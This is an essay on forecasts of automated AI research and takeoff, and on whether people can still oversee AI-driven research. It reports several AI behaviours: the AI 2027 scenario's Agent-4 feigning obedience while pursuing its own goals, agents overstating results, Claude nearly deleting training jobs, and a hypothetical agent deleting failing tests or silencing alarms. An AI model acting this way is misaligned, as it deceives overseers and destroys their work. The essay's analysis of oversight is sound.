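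| Doubling time | One-month task (167 hours) | Six-month task (1,000 hours) | One-year task (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | October 2029 | May 2030 |

In June 2028, the horizon would be about nine months of work if it doubled every four months, but little more than one month if it doubled every seven. An error in the doubling time grows with every doubling, while an error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount. The margin of error for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, could move the July 2028 date about five months later or ten months earlier. The four-month trend has held so far. It implies a horizon of 40 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and METR roughly estimates that model's horizon at about a working week.

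The horizon a milestone requires is harder to estimate. A company wouldn't replace its engineers with agents that fail half the time. If success falls with task length as gradually as in the earlier logistic example, requiring 80% success adds two doublings, or eight months. Real work could add much more. Inside OpenAI, agents working without help in October 2026 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Even if that horizon doubled every four months, they wouldn't reach six-month projects until the autumn of 2029.

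The forecaster also has to decide whether every doubling will take equally long. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called AI Futures Project, argues that the trend must eventually curve upwards, because an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months. The year-long horizon then arrives in November 2027 instead of July 2028. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in June 2029, and that date would be the same if the horizon had started at one minute instead of 12 hours. The assumed curve then matters more than the data, and experts strongly disagree about its shape.

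Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now prefers extrapolating coding uplift. In its simplest model, uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the group, estimated the current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. He thought an uplift of 20 would mark the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The added part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. But Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, and reaching 20 from there would take nearly four years.

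The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 therefore doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this doubling time considerably after allowing for an unusually strong model and other researchers' views. If staff always exaggerate to the same degree, the growth rate may still be about right, but it will be too high if they exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic about agents.

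The group got similar dates from extrapolating each of time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three extrapolations, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

A past trend in AI progress already includes the help that AI gave researchers during that period. A forecaster who extends the trend and then multiplies the result by the speedup AI gives researchers today counts that help twice. The AI Futures Project corrected a related mistake in August. Its model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI, which would have made its forecast dates too early.

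### AI 2027 as a model

The best-known takeoff forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent within a year. The scenario rests on two models. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the first milestone, a superhuman coder, will arrive, and gives a substantial chance that it will be in 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that it arrives in March 2027 and work out what would follow if training compute did not increase.

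| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job, faster and cheaply | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's job, faster and cheaply | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
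| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any person | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

The calculation divides the time people would need by how many times faster the AI systems work. At 25 times human speed, 19 years of research would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take less than one month. Because the speed rises during the research, the simulated time is about four months. In total, people would need 118 years to do what the AI systems do in 13 months. If all the speeds were half as high, the same work would take the AI systems a little over two years, which is still a fast takeoff by most standards.

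The inputs are partly reasoning and partly guesswork. To count as a superhuman coder, an AI system must let the company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that this makes coding about 100 times as fast, while experiments still take time to run and people still choose them. They estimate that research as a whole becomes five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would require coding to have taken up 81% of the work, so the estimate relies on teams reorganising their work to take advantage of code that can be written so quickly.

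Kokotajlo and Lifland reach their estimate of four years from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher by weighing three cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They give a 55% chance that it lacks some skills that new practice environments could teach. They give the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as a need for models that learn from far fewer examples, and think people would take years but not decades to overcome it.

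Much less evidence supports the later steps. The speed of 25 relies mainly on AI researchers' answers to hypothetical questions. For the last step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years for the time people would need, and from June 2027 to after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence. In a note added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast depends substantially on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so readers could easily miss how wide those intervals are.

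The story has two endings. Both begin with OpenBrain's fourth generation of agents, Agent-4, which appears to obey its developers while pursuing its own goals. If the company races ahead, Agent-4 shapes its successor to serve those goals. AI then kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. If the company slows down, it returns to models that people can monitor and eventually builds a superintelligence that a small committee controls. The ending depends on a decision by the company's leaders and on how hard such systems are to control, not on the takeoff model, so someone could accept every speed in the table and reject both endings.

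### How the authors have revised it

When the scenario came out, its authors regarded 2027 as the most likely year, but not as the middle of their range. Kokotajlo has said that the team's estimates were later by then. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, although the model gave December 2028.

In December 2025 they replaced the model, which moved the forecast dates for full coding automation three to five years later. The new model allowed much less speed-up from AI that automates only part of the work, and this change in method moved the dates more than eight months of new evidence did. The new model also tracks research taste separately from coding. Once AI does all the coding, extra code helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips, so a fast takeoff usually requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. After adjusting the results by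 judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and 60% within three years.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of METR's new tasks and newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

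The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this below 4%. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

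They reached this view with several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher between July and the end of 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and using self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The group also ran its old model and kept only the simulations where AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the group also required the contribution to have been only 1.2 in May.

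Discarding the simulations that don't match events is a reasonable way to update a model that is roughly right. But when a model gives an event a probability below 4% and it happens, the model itself may be wrong, and the few runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. Their revision also depends heavily on one estimate of Anthropic's total acceleration. With Ord's lower figure, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3, and the case for moving the dates would be much weaker.

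### What critics say

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. That fairly describes the scenario's form but is not an objection to any particular number in it. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, objects that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the real world's complexity, and that the world's inertia will delay any complete transformation of society. The delay matters less to the forecast's early steps, which take place inside one company that adopts its own tools at once, but the lack of practical skills matters more because research is also complex and messy.

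Naam supports that point by comparing forecasts with records from OpenAI and Google. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* imply that by next year AI should manage tasks that take people years, but the tasks in the records are much shorter and their length is growing more slowly. He doesn't blame the forecasters, because they had no such records when they built their models, but he thinks they should switch to these records now. His argument is strong against any date that comes from time horizons but weaker against METR's estimate of acceleration, because models can improve faster even if agents still need frequent help.

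More generally, models of this kind mostly formalise what their authors already believe. Someone who doubts that AI can acquire research taste will reject the 25-fold speed-up, and the simulation gives them no reason to change their mind. The model is still useful because it shows which assumptions people disagree about and how much the forecast depends on them.

### How large an explosion could be

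In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought simulated what would happen after AI fully automated AI R&D while the stock of chips stayed the same. Each run used different values for the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

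Davidson and Houlden define a year of progress as what software and hardware together have recently achieved in a year. The 118 years in *AI 2027* are instead how long a fixed group of people would need as the remaining ideas got harder to find. So the two forecasts are closer than they look, although *AI 2027* is still near the fast end of their range.

The AI Futures Project objects that Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on the decline in compute needed to reach a given level of performance, whereas the Project expects better research taste to drive an intelligence explosion. Its own model can also include growth in the stock of chips. But there are years of data on efficiency and no comparable record of AI's research taste.

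AI could improve hardware as well as software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, it helps build more factories and make more chips. The software loop is the quickest because it doesn't depend on factories.

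The slower loops could keep progress going after software improvements run out, so forecasts that leave them out may understate the chance of a takeoff lasting a few years. Lifland put the probability of a takeoff lasting less than three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%, partly because the model didn't include hardware. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. The slower loops also change who benefits, because one company with enough chips could go through a software explosion largely by itself, while an explosion in chip production would involve many companies and favour countries with a lot of industry.

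### Slower futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures, and people remain in charge of AI research in two of them. In one of those two, progress stalls. Curves that look exponential may turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. Research taste might remain a barrier to automation, chip factories or power grids might not keep up, or a sudden shock might cut the supply of compute.

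Even if AI progress stalled, much would change as people put existing models to use. In the first weeks of one Anthropic project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than people could fix them. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000 with today's models. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has stopped improving. But an S-curve looks exponential until it starts to flatten, so continued improvement is weak evidence that progress won't stall.

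In the second future, AI does most of the work of AI development and keeps making it more efficient, but people still set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each gain makes some other part of the work the bottleneck, so the pace of progress depends on how fast the organisation can find and remove bottlenecks. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could produce it, with progress perhaps two or three times as fast as before but no explosion.

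In the third future, AI systems design their own successors. Compute then determines the pace, and people mostly check the work. Anthropic has not given probabilities for the three futures, so nobody can score them as a forecast. They are mainly a guide to what to watch, such as whether people keep setting the direction as the rest of the work gets faster.

Others expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. By this reasoning, a model that passes every benchmark might still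 take decades to transform the economy, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument, noting that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election set by a constitution. The views differ on how much can happen in AI research before the rest of the world catches up. Frontier developers adopt new models within days and need no outside permission to use them in research, so slow adoption elsewhere is a poor guide to their pace. Slow adoption could still limit them indirectly, because they need customers to pay for the chips.

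### What researchers and companies expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research and finally runs the whole cycle.

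They disagreed about what would happen after that. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Eleven people named compute as a limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished generating ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected generating ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that generating ideas was easy and that the real difficulty was telling good ones from bad. Sixteen expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

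The gap between companies and universities is hard to interpret because both groups have reasons to be biased. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail, but companies also want to impress investors, and they attract people who believe in rapid progress. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career. The sample was also far from random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many had published on the subject or came through the interviewers' contacts. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

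Surveys that ask for dates can be unreliable. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI academic expected human-level AI in 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. This gap of almost seventy years suggests that most respondents hadn't thought much about timing.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that a frontier model can train its own successor without people at about 60% or more by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. If both figures are cumulative and it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the chance for 2028 is about 43%. Clark argues from public evidence that AI can already do most or all of the engineering. Like Anthropic, he thinks most progress in the field requires little originality. He gives 2027 the lower figure because he thinks some creativity is necessary, and AI hadn't yet shown much of it when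 he wrote in 2026.

Clark says that if no model has trained its own successor by the end of 2028, that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. This seems too strong, because a shortage of chips or an agreement to slow down could also cause a delay, and by his own figures there is up to a 40% chance that it won't happen by then. His milestone is also less demanding than full automation of AI research, since a model could train a successor by following known methods without finding better ones. He expects this to happen with smaller models first.

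OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which falls between Clark's two dates. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI gives no probability of reaching it. OpenAI announced its research intern on schedule in September 2026, but it defines success for its own goals, so it has some control over when it meets them.

### How past forecasts have done

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed the results as a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading developer reaching a $500 billion valuation two months after publication, but OpenAI took about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

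| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading developer's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading developer worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China merges its AI projects and puts compute first | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading developer secure against criminal hackers and insiders | By mid-2026 | Developers not secure against their own agents |

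Averaged across all the quantitative predictions, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Other ways of averaging gave 58% to 84%. By August 2026, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

An average like this can hide the quantity that matters most, which is AI's contribution to research speed. In February, that contribution was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the time they published. By November, it was ahead of schedule, according to their reading of METR's data. The change came from METR's access to a year of records that outsiders hadn't seen, not from a sudden speedup in the autumn. The authors also graded their own work, though they published the predictions and results for others to check.

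A forecast is also hard to judge when its published curve doesn't match its model. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The first number is a fair measure of the model, and the second of what readers saw.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research probably erred in the other direction. According to Mowshowitz, he expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Hiring and other causes account for part of that increase, so it is probably fairer to compare his forecast with the speed-up from AI alone, which is 1.7 times on METR's figures. By that comparison, AI added between two and five times as much speed as Greenblatt expected. But METR also said it wouldn't be surprised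 by a total speed-up of 1.3 times, of which AI's part would be about 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. The evidence therefore doesn't yet establish that his forecast was too low.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains one of Greenblatt's earlier mistakes in more detail. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it is about 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is still a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. This conflicts with the much larger and widening gap that Naam calculates from OpenAI's and Google's records. Naam's figures are better evidence because they come from measured success rates, but he compares them with extrapolations of METR's chart at 80% success,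 and small differences in reliability can change the resulting ratio considerably.

Cotra has also been too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, says that the time-horizon prediction she made in January for that year already looked clearly too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI proofs in the summer, she thought that prediction had failed too, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous. By November she was writing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

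Davidson's 2023 model underestimated the speed of AI progress for a different reason. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed. His original settings predicted human-level AI around 2040, while the same model with updated data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Errors in the inputs are easy to correct, but problems with the method are harder to fix, and a change of method moved the AI Futures Project's dates by years in December 2025.

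Some recent forecasts were too fast and others too slow, so there is no simple correction to apply to the next one. Participants in a survey about 2025 made both errors. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", a system more capable than leading experts in many fields, could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all but considers it unlikely to come true. He wishes Anthropic had defined the prediction more precisely and included earlier milestones, so that others could check whether it was on track well before the deadline.

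## Judging whether people can still follow the research

In the future that Anthropic considers most likely, AI does most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. People can do that only if they know what the AI systems are doing and why. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing code for errors. The paper's term "oversight gap" refers to the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets.

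Automation can widen this gap because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to check, and people who no longer do the work lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it. But agents also leave much fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor them constantly, which its staff would hardly accept for themselves. According to The Indian Express, METR's assessment was that people were still in control of the research at Anthropic this autumn, though a person in control can still approve work they have barely read.

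### How review falls behind

On most software teams, a colleague reads each change before it is added to the shared code. Suppose an engineer spends five hours a week reading other people's changes. If everyone produces eight times as much code, as at Anthropic, reading it all with the same care takes 40 hours, a full working week.

Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) that human review had become a bottleneck. Its customers had the same problem, and their reviewers skimmed many changes instead of reading them carefully. Anthropic responded by having a team of agents look for bugs in nearly every change, verify what they find and rank it by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In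 one case, the agents flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught the problem.

A person still has to approve each change. But the figures are counts of the agents' comments, so they don't show whether people now read more closely or rely on the agents' verdict.

In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. This is a real improvement, since the company's usual checks had missed all of these bugs, but the AI reviewer would still have missed most of them. Anthropic also describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes that Claude makes.

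People also review agents' requests for permission to run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. To test how carefully people read them, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

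Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so a researcher protecting a training run would probably be more careful. But the low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were just as low at the start of a session.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval and 3% of its requests to run commands. Plans give people more to disagree with, but the difference also suggests that human review is more useful for a few large decisions than for hundreds of small ones. Anthropic now uses the automated check by default for its own work. In one session, the check stopped Claude from shutting down processes and deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of chips.

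### How often people step in

When people correct the work, it is a sign that they are following it. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents may have finished much sooner than a person would, which would leave people less time to notice a problem.

Over the past year, Anthropic staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. This could be because Claude needs fewer corrections or because people have stopped checking its work as closely. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, but this doesn't fully distinguish between the two explanations, because a Claude model judges whether a session clearly succeeded without needing corrections. If both the user and that model missed a mistake, the session would count as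 a success.

Researchers also have less attention to give each agent, since a growing number at OpenAI run four or more at once. A company could compare how often people intervene with how many errors turn up later. If both fall, the agents have probably improved, but if interventions fall while later errors rise, people are probably missing more mistakes.

### What people learn when AI does the work

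An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude little more than some text and access to a cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Finding the cause would normally have taken a person two to three days, and the engineer missed what they would have learned about the cluster in that time.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured this kind of loss in a randomised experiment. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The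 largest difference was on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them more.

Results within the AI group depended on how people used the assistant:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
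| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with. Other trials found a similar pattern, though. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained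 a week later. The gains were largest among people who used the assistant to explain concepts.

None of these trials followed experienced researchers for months, so they are better evidence that people fail to acquire skills than that they lose skills they already have. A frontier developer's immediate concern is therefore its newer staff. The people who judge agents' work today learned to do so by writing code and running experiments themselves, and their successors may get much less of that practice. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents don't have to think through as many questions.

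Asking staff to practise without AI may not be enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

People also lose track of one another's work. One Anthropic employee recalled that asking a colleague for help with a script used to keep them somewhat aware of each other's work, which asking Claude doesn't do. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Such a person may have no reason to notice how little they understand until something breaks.

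### Checking a result and understanding it

People can sometimes be sure that a result is right without understanding it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, applies basic axioms of logic to check the argument for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

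Lean's community certified the proof the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, an independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file byte for byte.

The proof is therefore correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands it. Even Alpöge doesn't understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Reading the code at 500 lines a day would take about 93 years, and a reader could follow every step without seeing why the proof works.

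Mathematicians can wait for an explanation of a machine-checked proof, because the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands it. Most AI research has no checker like Lean. A proof starts from an exact statement and follows fixed rules, but the claim that filtering out near-duplicate pages helps a model learn mathematics is about what happens in training, so logic alone can't settle it. A program can confirm that the filter runs, and an agent can repeat the experiment and get the same score. But if the filter happens to keep pages that contain the test questions while removing many others, the score can rise every time even if the model is no better at mathematics. Someone has to ask why the score rose to discover the problem.

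Some engineering work is closer to mathematics in how exactly its results can be checked. If an agent rewrites code to make it faster, a program can time both versions and compare their outputs on many inputs. Nobody has an equally exact test for whether a research direction is promising or whether a model has become more useful. Benchmark scores are a substitute, but agents can exploit them.

Engineers already rely on code they don't read. Chan and colleagues compare AI with high-level programming languages, which let people build more complex software without writing the machine's own instructions. A program called a compiler produces those instructions, and hardly anyone checks them. But compilers follow fixed rules and rarely make mistakes, while an agent has to interpret a vague request and may get it wrong. Relying on an agent's unread work will be comparable to relying on a compiler's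 only for tasks where agents become about as dependable.

Researchers already accept AI checks in place of human ones in small ways. Kwa (2026) notes that Claude checked the mathematics behind his estimate of researcher uplift, but no second person did. Readers can check his algebra in an afternoon, but not a large codebase or a thousand experiments.

### What a company could measure

Chan and colleagues propose ways to track most of what a company would need to know about its oversight, but none for tracking whether staff can explain their decisions.

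| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes a person reads | Review records that note how thorough each review was | People can approve a change without reading it |
| Time per review | Software that classifies what researchers do on screen | Time doesn't measure attention |
| Errors found late | Records of each defect, when it came to light and who had reviewed the work | Some errors never come to light |
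| AI's part in major decisions | A short survey whenever someone approves a large training run or a release | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |
| What agents may do without approval | A list of permissions for each type of action | Managers may grant exceptions or approve requests automatically |
| Whether staff can explain a decision | An interview without AI, followed by a prediction | People may repeat an explanation they don't understand |

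The measures are more informative together. If AI plays a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work become more common, the company has more reason to worry than if only one of these happened. Tracking defects takes the most effort, because the company has to label AI's work and follow it for months. People may also disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis, and existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

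Comparing the changes that people read with those they didn't can also be misleading, since people tend to read the riskiest ones. A random sample avoids this. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month that nobody reads, and engineers then closely study 100 of them chosen at random. If five contain serious errors, the best estimate for the month is 500 changes with serious errors. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,130, and it would be higher if the engineers missed some errors.

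A company can find out what reviewers miss by planting errors. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate evaluation results in a closed copy of the company's research environment, and counting how often safeguards catch it. The same method would work for testing human reviewers, as it did in the experiment with dangerous commands.

Interviews come closest to measuring understanding. Before the duplicate-page filter goes into a large training run, a colleague could ask the person responsible why it helps and what result would have changed their mind. The colleague could then ask them to predict what would happen if the filter removed only half as many pages, and the team could run that experiment. Predicting the result of an experiment that an agent's explanation doesn't mention is harder than repeating the explanation. If staff predictions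 became less accurate from one project to the next, that would be a warning even if the models kept improving.

### Whether AI can keep people informed

AI systems can also read, summarise and explain research, so they might help people follow much more of it than people could alone. The evidence partly supports this. Anthropic's AI reviewer finds bugs that engineers miss, and its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who asked the AI for explanations did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without AI, or better.

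But explanations take time to absorb. Those participants needed 22 to 24 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 for those who handed over all the coding. Automation may free up that time, though a company can also use it for more research, which needs more oversight. With an eightfold rise in code, explanations have to save readers a great deal of effort just for them to understand the work as well as they did before.

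The explanations also have to be accurate. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval overstated their results, and a manager who read only their write-ups would have been misled. A different model could write the summary from the code and logs without seeing the agent's own account, and people could check a random sample of summaries against those records. But two models from the same developer may miss the same errors. Mathematicians trust the Riemann proof partly because several programs, written independently and in different ways, accepted it. A developer could get a similarly independent check from another company's model, but it might hesitate to show its research to a competitor's system.

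Even an accurate summary leaves things out, and whoever writes it decides what to include. In the filter example, a summary could correctly report the design, the code and the rise in scores without mentioning that some of the remaining pages contained test questions. An AI system would probably find the problem if someone asked it to look, but knowing to ask takes experience that people have mostly gained by running experiments themselves.

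The Riemann proof may be a useful test, because researchers are now trying to turn its code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow. If mathematicians can learn the new ideas from explanations written with AI and use them on other problems without AI's help, people may be able to later understand research they didn't do. AI research would be harder to catch up on, since the next model could arrive before anyone had finished explaining the last one.

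## Judging whether people can still understand the models

Someone could follow every step of a research project and still not understand the model it produced. Training sets the numbers inside a model, and nobody decides what each number does. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed". He sees large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and get harder to interpret as models become more capable.

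### What understanding a model means

In practice, understanding a model means being able to predict what it will do, explain why, and find its faults before they cause harm. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. After thousands of trials, its developer might predict that this will happen in 2% of tasks without knowing why, but the prediction would hold only for similar tasks. A developer who also knew that training had rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means could expect similar shortcuts elsewhere. An agent in charge of a training run might silence an alarm, and the developer would know to check for that first.

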